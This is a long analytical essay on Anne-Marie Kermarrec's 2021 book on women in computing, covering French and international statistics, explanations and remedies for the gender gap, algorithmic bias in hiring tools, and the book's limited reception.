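# Anne-Marie Kermarrec's book "Numérique, compter avec les femmes" (2021) and its reception

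## The book, its author and its argument about women in computing

Anne-Marie Kermarrec's *Numérique, compter avec les femmes* is a French book about why so few women study or work in computing. Odile Jacob published the 240-page paperback on 17 February 2021. *Numérique* means "digital", and as a noun it covers the whole field of computing, including its industry and uses. In the title, *compter avec* can mean both "count with" and "reckon with".

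Kermarrec, a French computer scientist born in 1970, works on distributed systems, in which many machines share a task and coordinate by exchanging messages. Academia Europaea, in *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, lists epidemic algorithms among her specialities. In these algorithms, each machine passes information to a few others, which do the same, so the information spreads through the network like an infection, without a central server. After her doctorate at Rennes in 1996, she worked at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, taught at Rennes, and spent 2000 to 2004 at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. She then became a research director at Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. In April 2015 she founded Mediego, a start-up that personalised content for online publishers, and ran it until 2019. She has been a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology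 in Lausanne, since January 2020.

In *IC Professor appointed to the French Academy of Sciences*, an EPFL news article, Tanya Petersen writes that the book draws on Kermarrec's experience in academia and as an entrepreneur. Her entrepreneurial experience comes from Mediego. Petersen also quotes Kermarrec's description of the book's range, from "the small number of women Nobel laureates" to "biases in AI".

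Kermarrec summarised her argument for a seminar talk on 28 May 2021 that had the same title as the book. Her summary appears in the Institut Émilie du Châtelet's programme *Sexe et genre* (2021). She writes that digital technology now reaches every part of life, more than ever since the pandemic, but she describes the field as a disaster area for parity, meaning equal or near-equal numbers of women and men. She says that too few girls choose computing in higher education, and that few of the women who make a career in it break the glass ceiling, the unstated barriers that keep women from senior posts. She adds that deep-rooted social stereotypes still affect the sector. She then discusses some of the women who pioneered computing and ends with a few suggestions for speeding up change.

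Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the Collège de France in Paris, draws on the book in *Histoire de la masculinisation d'une science*, his chapter in Combes's collection *Genre et sciences* (2025). He cites nine pages of it for the point that many women take computing courses in India, China, South America and the Maghreb, where people regard computing as perfectly suitable work for women. He also repeats Kermarrec's hope for a world in which girls find computing as attractive as medicine and have a legitimate place in it, which she wants to happen "fast". The chapter gathers much of the evidence that can be used to check her argument.

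### Few girls choose computing

French school figures support Kermarrec's starting point. Until 2018, pupils in the general lycée chose a broad stream, and girls made up 47% of the science stream in 2015-2016. A reform then replaced the streams with separate specialities, which revealed a gap that the old system had hidden. Leroy reports that girls are 40% of the pupils who take mathematics and 15% of those who take the new speciality in computing. *La Femme Invisible dans le numérique* (Pierre-Brossolette, Alberti and colleagues, 2023) is a report by France's Haut Conseil à l'Égalité, an independent body that advises the prime minister on equality between women and men. It cites a survey in which 7% of teenage girls wanted to go into the digital field, against 29% of boys.

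Kermarrec's comparison with medicine rules out fear of hard or scientific subjects as the explanation for girls avoiding engineering. According to an Inria notice for a talk by Éric Macé in March 2025, French girls avoid engineering courses, where success is all but certain, yet dominate medical studies, where many students fail.

The table shows women's share of the field in France from school to senior posts, using the latest figures from Leroy and the Haut Conseil.

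| Stage | Women | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speciality at the lycée | 15% | since the 2018 reform | Leroy |
| First degree in computing | 16% | 2018 | Leroy |
| Master's degree | 23% | 2022 | Leroy |
| Doctorate | 24% | 2022 | Leroy |
| University lecturers | 25% | 2022 | Leroy |
| University professors | 16% | 2022 | Leroy |
| Information and communication technology industry | 19% | 2023 | Leroy |
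| Technical jobs in the digital sector | 16% | 2020 | Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues |
| Leadership posts in the French Tech 120 start-ups | 22% | 2022 | Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues |

These figures cover different people in different years, so they do not track any one group of students. Still, women make up a larger share of doctoral students than of undergraduates. This fits poorly with the idea that French universities steadily drive women out of computing, and it suggests that some women enter the subject late, from other disciplines or other countries. As Kermarrec says, women's share is lowest at the start of their studies, and it is especially low in the most prestigious programmes. Women made up 4% of the students whom the École polytechnique admitted in 2023 through the preparatory track in mathematics, physics and computing.

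Other rich countries do not do much better. Women make up 25% of computing undergraduates in the United States, 23% in the United Kingdom, 17% in the Netherlands and 9% in Switzerland, where Kermarrec now teaches. In India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, the share is above 40%. Such a wide spread is strong evidence against any fixed difference in aptitude, but weaker evidence about causes. These countries differ in wages, schooling, family expectations and much else, and the counts alone do not show which of these differences matter.

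### The glass ceiling

Kermarrec's second claim, that few women in computing reach the top, is harder to settle. Leroy accepts that women in academic careers face barriers, but thinks these look weaker in computing than in other disciplines. At Inria and at the computing institute of the CNRS, France's national research centre, women's share of senior research posts is almost the same as their share of junior ones. At the universities, women are 25% of computing lecturers and 16% of professors. He considers this gap fairly small compared with the one in biology, where the figures are 54% and 32%.

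He is clearly right if the gap is measured in percentage points, since women's share falls by 9 points between the two grades in computing and by 22 in biology. Most of the contrast disappears in proportional terms, with falls of 36% in computing and 41% in biology. Leroy also reports that since 2012 women's share of senior posts has risen markedly in biology, physics and chemistry but stagnated in computing.

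Siegel, Maumet and colleagues (2023) provide a better test in *Gender-equality committee at IRISA and Inria Rennes center, France*. They use the "masculine advantage index", the proportion of men who hold senior posts divided by the proportion of women who do. If 36% of the men in a department and 24% of the women were professors, the index would be 1.5. A value of 1 would mean no gap. For French computing in 2021, they report 1.05 at the CNRS and Inria and 1.56 at the universities. Leroy's claim therefore holds for the research institutes. At the universities, a man in a computing post was about one and a half times as likely as a woman to be a professor, which is close to what one would expect from Kermarrec's phrase.

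The index does not show what causes the gap. Biased promotion would produce a gap of this kind, but so would women applying later or less often, or departments having hired fewer women 20 years earlier. Data that follow people over time are more informative. For example, ETAPS, a European conference body for software research, reports that among early-career researchers in Europe, the ratio of men to women grew with the time since their first publication. This pattern, known in the field as the "leaky pipeline", shows that women leave academic computing faster than men, but it does not show why they leave.

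The evidence that women in companies face a ceiling specific to computing is weak. Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues report that women made up 29% of the French digital workforce in 2020, a figure that includes sales, personnel and other non-technical jobs. In 2022, women held 22% of leadership posts in the French Tech 120, a group of start-ups, and 20% in the CAC 40, the largest companies on the Paris stock exchange. Women were therefore no scarcer at the top of these start-ups than at the top of large French companies. However, Langlais and Nogué (2024), in *Comment promouvoir et renforcer la place des femmes dans les entreprises industrielles*, a session summary from France's academy of technologies, note that the pay gap between men and women in computing widens as careers progress.

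### Stereotypes and forgotten pioneers

Much of the imbalance seems to arise before university, and Kermarrec argues that stereotypes put girls off computing. The best support for this is the history of computing degrees in the United States. Women's share of them climbed from 1968 to a peak of 37% in 1984, then fell to around 20%, while in the other sciences and engineering it kept rising. The cause of the fall must be specific to computing, because aptitude does not change in a decade and general prejudice against women in science would have held back physics and chemistry too.

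Leroy's proposed explanation is the personal computer. Before it arrived, the public knew little about computing and schools hardly taught it, so few people had prejudices about who should do it. Companies such as IBM hired graduates of any background and trained them. Once people had computers at home, popular culture portrayed computer scientists as geeks, hackers or entrepreneurs in their garages, all of them male. Teenagers encountered these images when they were choosing what to study. Many boys liked the promise of mastery and self-made success, while many girls found the figures antisocial or pointless.

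The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and Leroy describes a second change that would have had a similar effect. In the 1970s, British and American universities set up computing departments. To gain respectability, these departments copied the closed and very male habits of the mathematics and physics departments their first professors came from.

The number of women in computing held steady or rose slightly after 1985, but so many men entered the field that women became a minority. This complicates the way Kermarrec puts the problem. Isabelle Collet, a researcher whose work Leroy follows closely, concludes that the real question is why so many more boys arrived. According to Numeum's reading note on Collet's book about women in the digital field, *Les oubliées du numérique* (2023), one chapter attacks the "pretext" of natural differences between girls and boys and stresses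 the role of upbringing.

The pioneers matter to this argument because they show that programming was once women's work. Six women programmed the ENIAC, a 1945 American computer, by rewiring the machine for each new program, and historians recovered their names only in the 1990s. In 1952, Grace Hopper had a working compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code, when colleagues were telling her it was impossible. In 1961, Marion Créhange defended France's first doctoral thesis in computing.

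Ada Lovelace, the most famous woman in this history, wrote what many regard as the first program in 1842, but Leroy notes that her work had no influence on modern computing because it was forgotten until the 1980s. In the early period of computing, men designed and built the machines, and many of the women did demanding work for low pay and little credit. The history can show that computing is not male by nature, but there is only indirect evidence on whether telling girls about Hopper changes what they study. Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues name the lack of female role models as one of the main reasons why women avoid scientific courses, along with discouragement from family and friends and fear of sexism.

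### School, or the men already in the field

For International Women's Day in March 2021, EPFL brought Kermarrec together with two colleagues, Sabine Süsstrunk and Carmela Troncoso, for a discussion. Petersen reports in *Does computer science still have a 'woman problem'?* that Kermarrec wanted to tackle the structural problems in education that keep girls out long before university, while Troncoso, who works on security and privacy, wanted people to make discrimination more visible and think actively about the role of men in changing things. Inria also published an interview with Kermarrec on 8 March, with a title praising her strong commitment to diversity in the field.

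The counts support Kermarrec's view of where most of the loss happens. Mathematics may contribute to it from an early age. According to the Inria notice, French girls are ahead of boys in mathematics at the start of primary school but behind them by the end.

Evidence for Troncoso's concern comes more from surveys and testimony than from counts. According to Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues, 35% of women on digital courses have experienced sexist behaviour. That share is high, though similar to the 38% for science and technology courses as a whole.

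Slides from LIP6, a computing laboratory in Paris, quote women who had an easy time while employers were short of staff. "They needed me", one recalls. A recruiter told another that she was too emotional for computing. According to the slides, the women faced sexist jokes, harassment, contempt and discrimination when jobs became scarce. For *Pourquoi certains métiers ne se féminisent pas* (2021), Le Temps spoke to a mechanical engineering student at EPFL who could count the women in a lecture hall very quickly. Helene Füger, the school's equality delegate, told the newspaper that women in a very small minority often have to justify their choice, and that this eases once women make up about 30% of the group.

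Testimony of this kind cannot establish how common an experience is, because the people who speak up are not a random sample. It can show how such experiences arise, and here it suggests that women's treatment depends partly on the job market and partly on how many women work in the field. It also brings the two professors' positions closer together, because if fear of sexism is one reason girls avoid computing, the conduct of men already in the field is one cause of the shortage of girls studying it at school.

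### Remedies

Kermarrec offers suggestions rather than a solution. She emphasizes schooling, and *Les enseignantes*, an EPFL article on digital education, argues for training teachers from the earliest school years because they influence pupils. Measured results are easier to find at higher levels of education.

The most striking results come from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, whose computing school is among the best in the world. In 1995 women were 7% of its intake. The school surveyed its students and found that earlier programming experience, which mostly boys had, did little to predict how well they would later do. It stopped requiring that experience and gave less weight to school marks and more to motivation. It also split the introductory programming course into four levels, added courses on applications such as robotics, trained its teaching assistants on gender and paired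 new women students with older ones. By 2000 women were 42% of the intake.

Leroy stresses that the number of men stayed at about 100 a year while the number of women grew from 5 in 1991 to around 100 today. In the early 1990s, more than half of the women had switched to other subjects after two years. Now over 90% stay, the same share as men.

The case shows that an elite department can reach parity, but it is less certain how far this generalises. Women's share had dropped back to 25% by 2010, and the school needed new surveys and new measures to reach 50% in 2018, so keeping the gains takes continued effort. Carnegie Mellon also had money and was doubling its intake, so it avoided conflict over places. A famous university that draws applicants from a whole country can fill half its seats with women without adding many to the national total, although Leroy says that its work with school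 teachers brought in more strong applications from girls.

Rennes, where Kermarrec spent much of her career, is a test case for the promotion of women. IRISA, the city's joint computing laboratory, and the local Inria centre set up an equality working group in 2017. The group started a mentoring scheme, women-only lunches and programming workshops for schoolgirls, and helped women prepare applications. The management set out simple criteria for the *habilitation*, the further thesis that opens the way to a professorship. Harassment training was compulsory, and more than 90% of the staff took it.

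Siegel and colleagues count 9 women among the 26 people promoted between 2017 and 2022, compared with 2 among 28 between 2008 and 2016. The masculine advantage index fell from 1.50 in 2018 to 1.25 in 2021. The numbers are small, there was no comparison group, and the period coincided with #MeToo and a general change of mood. Yet the change in promotions is large, and promotion is where the group had concentrated much of its help. Women's share of the staff rose much less, from 19.5% to 21.6% in five years. A laboratory can promote the women it already has far more quickly than it can find new ones, so these figures again fit Kermarrec's account of where the bottleneck is.

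Quotas are the most contested remedy. France already uses numerical targets in other areas. *Les quotas*, an article on women's careers in university computing, cites a 2011 law requiring company boards to be at least 40% women and a 2012 law whose targets for the public service rose to 40% by 2018. Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues want quotas for digital jobs and courses as well. Leroy points out that France's *écoles normales supérieures*, the elite colleges that train teachers and researchers, long reserved a set number of places for each sex, which he says would now be illegal discrimination. If he is right, quotas on courses would require a change in the law, whereas Carnegie Mellon reached half women by changing what it required of applicants.

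## What the book says about AI, data and responsibility

Artificial intelligence is one of the book's many themes. Kermarrec's list of its contents includes bias in AI and "sex robots", and Petersen, writing when the book had just come out, mentions sexual harassment in Silicon Valley. Bias in AI appears among topics about how society treats women, which suggests that Kermarrec sees it as part of the same problem as the shortage of women in computing.

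Neither description includes her examples of biased systems or the names of the people she holds responsible for them. Her criticism of schooling is about the shortage of women, not how AI systems behave.

Her attitude to technology is clearer, and it is positive. In her summary for the Institut Émilie du Châtelet seminar, which leaves AI out, she calls the digital sector "si prometteur" ("so promising") and describes a complicated love affair between computing and women. She objects that women are missing from a field worth joining. She was still positive three years later, when President Macron appointed her to France's Presidential Science Council. Petersen (2024) reports in *The impact of science continues to grow in our societies* that she welcomed his wish to put science at the heart of political strategy and said that AI, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty particularly concerned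 her. She made those remarks well after the book came out, so they show her general outlook rather than the book's contents.

### How a system learns bias

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into a result. Algorithmic bias occurs when a system systematically treats groups of people differently in ways its task does not justify. It can arise unintentionally, because in machine learning the system, rather than a programmer, derives the rules for a decision. Programmers supply training data, usually a large set of past examples, and the system finds rules that reproduce their outcomes as closely as it can.

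In an invented example, 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply to a company, and its recruiters hire 200 of the men and 100 of the women. The company then trains a model on these 1,000 decisions to predict how likely its recruiters are to hire an applicant. Because all the applicants are equally qualified, the model cannot use qualifications to predict who was hired, but it can use sex. It gives each man a score of 200/500, or 0.40, and each woman a score of 100/500, or 0.20.

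The way the company uses these scores can make the disparity worse. Its recruiters hired one woman for every two men, but if it interviews everyone who scores above 0.30, it will interview all the men and none of the women. Checking the model against past decisions would not reveal the problem, because the scores match those decisions perfectly. The mistake was to train the model to predict whom the recruiters would hire, when the company wanted to know who could do the job.

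Deleting the "sex" field may not help. Suppose 250 of the women, and none of the men, mention a women's sports club on their CVs. The recruiters hired 50 of these women, the same rate as for the other women, so the model still gives them 0.20. The recruiters hired 250 of the other 750 applicants (500 men and 250 women), so the model gives each of them 0.33. Women who don't mention the club now score the same as the men, but those who do still fall below the cut-off.

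Real CVs contain many clues of this kind, such as first names, schools, hobbies and career breaks. A model that combines enough of them can predict most applicants' sex, and the scores move back towards 0.40 and 0.20. Deleting the field also makes it harder for a company to check whether its model treats men and women differently, because it no longer knows its applicants' sex.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

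This example resembles a well-known real case. In *L'intelligence artificielle a été conçue par des hommes pour des hommes*, an opinion article for Le Temps, Collet (2021) writes that Amazon set out in 2014 to build software to sort job applications. One of the people who disclosed the project said it would take in CVs and pick out the five best. Amazon trained the software on CVs received over ten years. In tests the software tended to reject women, and the company ended the project after three years.

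According to Collet, men had had better careers at Amazon, so the software learned that men suited the company better. In her view, it exposed the company's latent sexism rather than malfunctioning. The case is good evidence that a real company's records can produce a biased tool without anyone writing a rule against women. It is weaker evidence about the recruiters, because the bias could have arisen in two ways.

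Men probably sent in most of the CVs for technical jobs. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and fair recruiters hire 40% of each. A model trained on both hired and rejected applicants will score men and women equally, at 0.40, so bias in such a model would point to biased decisions. A model trained only on the CVs of people the company hired will learn from 360 men and 40 women. It may treat signs of being male as signs of being suitable, so a shortage of women can bias it even if every recruiter is fair. Collet does not specify which method Amazon used, so her verdict on the company goes further than the case supports.

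Responsibility is even more spread out in another of Collet's examples. She writes that a Google image search for *écoliers* (schoolboys) brings up children going to school, while *écolières* (schoolgirls) brings up sexualised young women in mock uniforms. She does not accuse Google of sexism. Most people who type *écolières* click on erotic images, so the search engine treats those images as the most relevant, and erotic sites supply plenty of photographs with that label. Users and website owners created the pattern, but Google chose to treat clicks as a measure of relevance.

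### Whether more women developers would reduce bias

None of this implies that women would build less biased systems, a claim that needs separate evidence.

*Mixité et intelligence artificielle* (2019), a dossier from France's human rights league (LDH), argues that mixed teams would help prevent algorithmic discrimination. One of its examples of biased data is a face recognition system whose training images are 90% men. A team that included women might notice sooner that the system worked badly on women's faces. Collet calls having more women in digital jobs a "first step" towards a fairer world. Her most persuasive examples concern what developers think of building. Early smartphone health apps recorded weight, heartbeats and steps but not menstrual cycles, a feature that might have interested half the population but directly concerned only 10% of developers. In 2020 she and two journalism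 students asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, where to buy condoms and where to buy sanitary products. Siri answered the first question but did not understand the second.

These examples fit the claim that male teams overlook women's needs, but they cannot show that mixed teams would have done better. To test that, researchers need to compare men's and women's work on the same task. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison, from a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women. Around 80% of the engineers were taking an intensive university course, and the rest were freelancers.

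Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers already had these people's results on a standardised OECD test, so they could check the predictions. To isolate the effect of gender, they also had the algorithms assess pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

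The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. "Skewed" data here means a sample that left out some kinds of people in a way that misrepresented the rest.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they varied less, not because bias fell |
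| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who had only the reminder |

Most of the bias came from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence of less biased code from women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed weaker unconscious associations between gender and careers on a psychological test.

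This counts against the idea that women's code is much fairer, but it does not rule out a small difference. About 116 of the 400 engineers (29%) were women, or 29 in each group if they were evenly spread. The 8.2 million predictions do not make up for the small number of women, because the experiment compares programmers, and predictions from the same program are not independent evidence about the person who wrote it.

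The experiment did find that averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's, because two men's errors tended to be more alike. If two predictions have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. To use invented values, averaging removes only 10% of the variance when ρ is 0.8, but 40% when ρ is 0.2.

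However, averaging cannot remove an error that both programs share. If both score women five points too low, their average will also be five points too low. The result therefore supports mixed teams much more strongly on grounds of accuracy than on grounds of fairness to women.

The experiment also does not test Collet's point about products. The researchers chose the task, the data and the quantity to predict, so the engineers could not decide to collect better data, add a missing feature or refuse to build the tool. If women developers make a difference, it may well be in those decisions. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

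### Correcting the data

Collet also suggests testing a system's results and adjusting its training data until the results match the values that the company, or society, wants to promote. The experiment supports this more strongly than it supports hiring more women developers, since most of the bias came from the data.

In the invented hiring example, the company could count each of the 100 women it hired as 2.67 women. The model would then learn from about 267 hired women and 400 rejected ones, a hiring rate of 40%, and would score women the same as men. The calculation is easy because the example assumes that the men and women are equally qualified. A real company has to judge how many women fair recruiters would have hired, and it cannot work that out from the training data.

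Someone therefore has to choose the target and answer for it. Engineers can carry out the correction, but managers usually decide what data to buy, what the model should predict and how much time to spend on checks. Collet accepts that the correction is difficult, partly because deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, is opaque. Its rules consist of a great many numerical settings, and nobody can simply read from them which features of a CV lowered a score.

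### Language models in hiring

Amazon's tool learned from one company's files, whereas large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a huge range of text. Their developers then train them further to change how they respond. A company can ask such a model to rank applicants without supplying any hiring records. The model may have learned stereotypes about men's and women's work from the text, but the further training may have reduced their effect or even led it to favour women. The Amazon case is therefore a poor guide to how biased these models are, or even to which sex they favour.

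The gender swap that Cowgill and colleagues used also works for testing a language model that scores CVs. A researcher gives the model the same CV many times, changing only the applicant's name or stated sex, and compares the scores. The test needs many pairs of CVs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and a range of occupations, because it might favour men for one job and women for another.

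In Université Laval's *Trois questions sur les biais de genre liés à l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Gaëlle Falcon, director of the university's institute for equity and diversity, explains how AI in a sense creates new gender biases. According to the article, women often suffer discrimination when organisations use AI to make decisions, notably about jobs and credit. This general claim does not establish how any particular language model rates men and women with the same CV.

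### Trust and privacy

Neither trust nor privacy appears among the themes in the descriptions of the book. The descriptions are only a few lines long, so Kermarrec may discuss both in the book's 240 pages, but neither seems to be a main subject.

Privacy is a major subject of Kermarrec's research, which is separate from the book's argument. She works on decentralised learning, in which many machines train a shared model without gathering their data in one place. Hospitals could use it to learn from patient records that never leave each hospital. In each round, every machine trains its copy of the model on its own data, sends the copy to a few neighbours and averages it with the copies it receives. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024), which Kermarrec co-wrote, had 100 machines train on 16 photographs each and showed that other machines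 could reconstruct recognisable versions of the pictures from the models they received. Its proposed method, Shatter, splits each machine's model into fragments and sends them out through several "virtual nodes", so that no recipient gets a whole model or can tell which machine a fragment came from. With 16 virtual nodes per machine, three standard attacks became infeasible, provided that the participants follow the rules and do not pool what they receive. *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2025) instead adds random noise that almost cancels out when the machines average their models. *Mosaic Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2026) also splits models into fragments, but mainly to improve performance, and reports accuracy up to 12 percentage points higher than with an earlier method. All this work concerns who can see the data rather than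 whether the data are fair, so a network of companies could keep all its hiring files private and still train a model that scores women lower than men.

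## How institutions, the press and readers received the book

A search that included Le Monde and its computing blog Binaire, the Rennes daily Ouest-France, Le Temps, Radio France and the Swiss broadcaster RTS found no review of Kermarrec's book. It did find an invitation to speak, a laboratory's reading list, publicity from her employer and two citations by another computer scientist. Her reputation as a researcher makes it harder to tell how people received the book, because an institution that invites or honours her may mention it without anyone there having formed an opinion of it.

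### The seminar of May 2021

Kermarrec's invitation to a seminar on 28 May 2021 is the most independent sign of institutional interest in the book, because neither organiser employed her and both specialise in gender rather than computing. One organiser was the Institut Émilie du Châtelet, a federation for research on women, sex and gender. The other was a chair on equality between women and men, from school to the workplace, at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (CNAM), a Paris institution known for teaching working adults.

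Their seminar series brings the life sciences together with the humanities and social sciences. Three months after the book came out, they scheduled a two-and-a-half-hour online session on a Friday afternoon, with Kermarrec as the only listed speaker. The book very probably prompted the invitation, since her talk had the same title and her biographical note mentioned it.

The organisers evidently thought Kermarrec and her subject worth hearing, but they may not have agreed with her, since academics also invite people they expect to argue with. She wrote the summary on the programme herself, and the search found no account of the discussion or the attendance. An account would have been valuable, because this audience was well placed to challenge her. Her summary starts from the small number of girls in computing, and gender researchers may well have known Collet's argument that the real puzzle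 is why so many boys took it up.

### A laboratory's bookshelf

The equality group at IRISA and the Inria centre in Rennes includes Kermarrec's book on its list of feminist books related to computing. According to an early version of the list, IRISA had bought some of the titles and left them in its cafeteria for anyone to borrow. That version includes Collet's *Les oubliées du numérique* but not Kermarrec's book, which had probably not come out yet.

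Kermarrec's book appears in IRISA's *Feminist Literature for Computer Scientists*, a shared page where people can suggest books for the group to buy. The group probably added it within about seven months of publication. New entries seem to go at the bottom of each table, and some of the Amazon links include the date when someone searched for the linked book. The nearest dates above and below Kermarrec's entry are 24 March and 22 September 2021.

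A later version on IRISA's website is a plain table of 45 titles. It appears to be a catalogue of the shelf, because it includes all 20 books that the early version marked as available and none of the six listed there without a copy or a link. If so, the laboratory not only listed Kermarrec's book but also obtained a copy.

That is a modest compliment. The shared page has no ratings, and its comments section contains only a link to an Amazon wish list. Kermarrec spent much of her career in Rennes, so former colleagues may have chosen the book because they knew her. They also had few alternatives in French. Judging by the titles, only five of the 45 are French works about computing or AI, including hers and Collet's. A group that wanted French-speaking colleagues to read about the subject would have had good reason to buy her book, whatever it thought of the argument.

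### Publicity from EPFL

EPFL has mentioned the book in at least two articles, both by its own journalist, Tanya Petersen. In March 2021, in a clause about the Women's Day discussion, Petersen introduced it as a book Kermarrec had just written. She gave it two sentences in a later article, which announced that the French Academy of Sciences had chosen Kermarrec as one of eighteen new members for 2025. Those sentences cover the book's title, subject, origins in Kermarrec's career and Kermarrec's own description of its range.

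Neither article assesses the book. Praise from EPFL would have been weak evidence anyway, because a university has good reason to speak well of its professors, and by the time of the election Kermarrec was also its associate vice-president for doctoral and lifelong education. The same EPFL writer wrote both articles, so the two mentions are not independent.

The Academy's election of Kermarrec was an independent judgement, but there is no sign that the Academy was judging the book or endorsing her views on women in computing. It had already given her awards in 2011 and 2017, years before she published the book. Petersen lists these awards alongside her research on large distributed systems and does not connect the book with the Academy's decision.

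### The press

The closest thing to press coverage of Kermarrec herself is the interview that Inria, a former employer, published on 8 March 2021. An interviewer mainly gives an author room to present her case and, unlike a reviewer, does not have to judge whether it succeeds.

Newspapers were interested in the subject. On 6 March 2021, 17 days after the book's publication, Le Temps printed an interview with Isabelle Collet, *Il faudrait dire aux filles* (Police, 2021), ahead of a debate at FIFDH, Geneva's film festival and forum on human rights, on whether algorithms are sexist. The interview filled the equivalent of about three and a half A4 sheets. Bias in AI is one of the themes of Kermarrec's book, and Le Temps has its offices in Lausanne, where she teaches. In the same year the newspaper also ran an article by Collet on AI and a report of its own on why some occupations attract so few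 women.

So a lack of interest in women and technology is a poor explanation for the missing review, at least at Le Temps. More likely, journalists who needed an expert on gender and computing turned to Collet, who had specialised in the subject for many years, while Kermarrec was known for distributed systems. Newspapers also review only a small share of the books they receive, and Le Temps may have covered Kermarrec's book in an article that the search missed.

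The lack of reviews makes it especially hard to tell what criticisms readers had of the book. None of the items about it contains an objection, but seminar programmes, reading lists and staff announcements seldom criticise the books they mention. The absence of objections is therefore not evidence that readers found the argument convincing.

### Readers

The search found no signed reader reviews or ratings. Even a handful would be weak evidence of public opinion, because people who rate a book have chosen both to read it and to post. With only five ratings, one reader giving one star instead of five would lower the average by 0.8.

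A distributor's record lists Kermarrec's book as available from the publisher, which suggests that Odile Jacob kept it on sale but does not show how many copies sold. The search found no library holdings beyond the probable copy in Rennes.

The same laboratory may be the best place to look for actual readers. According to IRISA, doctoral students there set up and run a reading circle, open to other doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, to discuss the books on the list. Kermarrec describes this career stage as the one where women who have chosen computing begin to approach the glass ceiling. The search found no record of a session on her book.

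### Citations in research and official reports

The search found scholarly citations of the book only in a chapter by Leroy, published four years after it. One of these citations is substantial, because Kermarrec's book is Leroy's only source for his point that many women take computing courses in some other parts of the world. Elsewhere in the chapter he cites a figure for India from another study, but he relies on Kermarrec alone for China, South America and the Maghreb.

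This is a sign of trust from a specialist, but the claim needs some care because Leroy also writes that women's share of computing undergraduates passes 40% only in a few Asian countries such as India. The two statements are compatible if "numerous" can mean 30% or 35%, which would still be about double the French figure of 16%. Leroy gives no numbers for the places outside India, so readers who want them have to consult Kermarrec's book and check her sources.

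In his other citation, at the end of the chapter, he quotes her hope for change (p. 16). This shows that he sides with her, but it does not test whether her explanation of the problem is right. He does not discuss her account of the glass ceiling, although his own chapter takes a milder view of it.

Official use of the book is harder to trace. On 7 March 2024, the French Senate held a conference on women and AI to mark International Women's Day, and Darcos, Lavarde and colleagues (2024) published the proceedings as a parliamentary report. The three round tables covered why so few women work in AI, whether AI is sexist and how it could help equality. The programme lists eight speakers, including university researchers and staff from Google, Amazon Web Services and Lenovo, but not Kermarrec.

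Much of the discussion would still have been familiar to her. Laure Darcos, the senator who chaired the first round table, argued that the lack of women in the field increases the risk of sexist bias in algorithms, and said her committee believed strongly in role models and women's networks. She also complained that a New York Times list of key figures in AI, published the previous December, included no women.

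This overlap does not show that the book influenced Darcos, and an explicit citation would be better evidence. France's human rights league had linked mixed teams to algorithmic discrimination in 2019, two years before the book, and Darcos credited her worldwide figures to a Unesco network of women working on AI ethics. By 2024 these arguments were common enough that a senator could have picked them up in many places.

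### Comparison with Collet's *Les oubliées du numérique*

The search found more about the reception of Collet's book, published in 2019, than about that of Kermarrec's. In October 2019, Lyonel Kaufmann's blog relayed an interview in which Collet told the newspaper 20 Minutes that men had designed, programmed and installed the digital world. She also said that the shortage of women was the same in every Western country and was not inevitable. The interview is not a review, but it is press coverage tied to the book, and the search found none for Kermarrec's.

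The website of the trade body Numeum also carries a reading note on the book, dated August 2020. The note mainly summarises the contents, including an opening chapter on critical thinking as "intellectual self-defence", and mentions Collet's proposals for bringing women into the sector. Companies that struggle to recruit have a reason to want such proposals, so the note is better evidence of the book's usefulness to employers than of its scholarly merit.

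Computer scientists recommended it too. In the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, the French computing society, Mermet and Gaudel (2024) examine what happened to the French Wikipedia page on Alice Recoque, an engineer who helped design two important French minicomputers. In November 2015 a contributor opened a debate on deleting the page, calling its sources unconvincing and in some cases suspect. Wikipedia kept the page. In a footnote, Mermet and Gaudel recommend *Les oubliées du numérique* without giving reasons.

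The search found no academic journal review of Kermarrec's book or of *Les oubliées du numérique*. *Isabelle Collet, Le numérique est l'affaire de toutes* (Tadlaoui-Brahmi, 2025), published in the journal *Recherches féministes*, reviews Collet's 2025 book.

The difference in attention is not a reliable guide to which book is better. Collet's came out more than a year earlier, and by then she had worked on gender and digital technology for about fifteen years. Journalists and professional bodies already had reasons to consult her, so some of the attention probably went more to her than to the book.

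Leroy cites both books in his chapter. His central argument about the arrival of men in the 1980s owes much to an earlier book by Collet, *L'Informatique a-t-elle un sexe ?* (2006). He takes only the subtitle from *Les oubliées du numérique*, that women's absence from the digital world is not inevitable. He draws part of his evidence for this claim from Kermarrec's pages on other countries.
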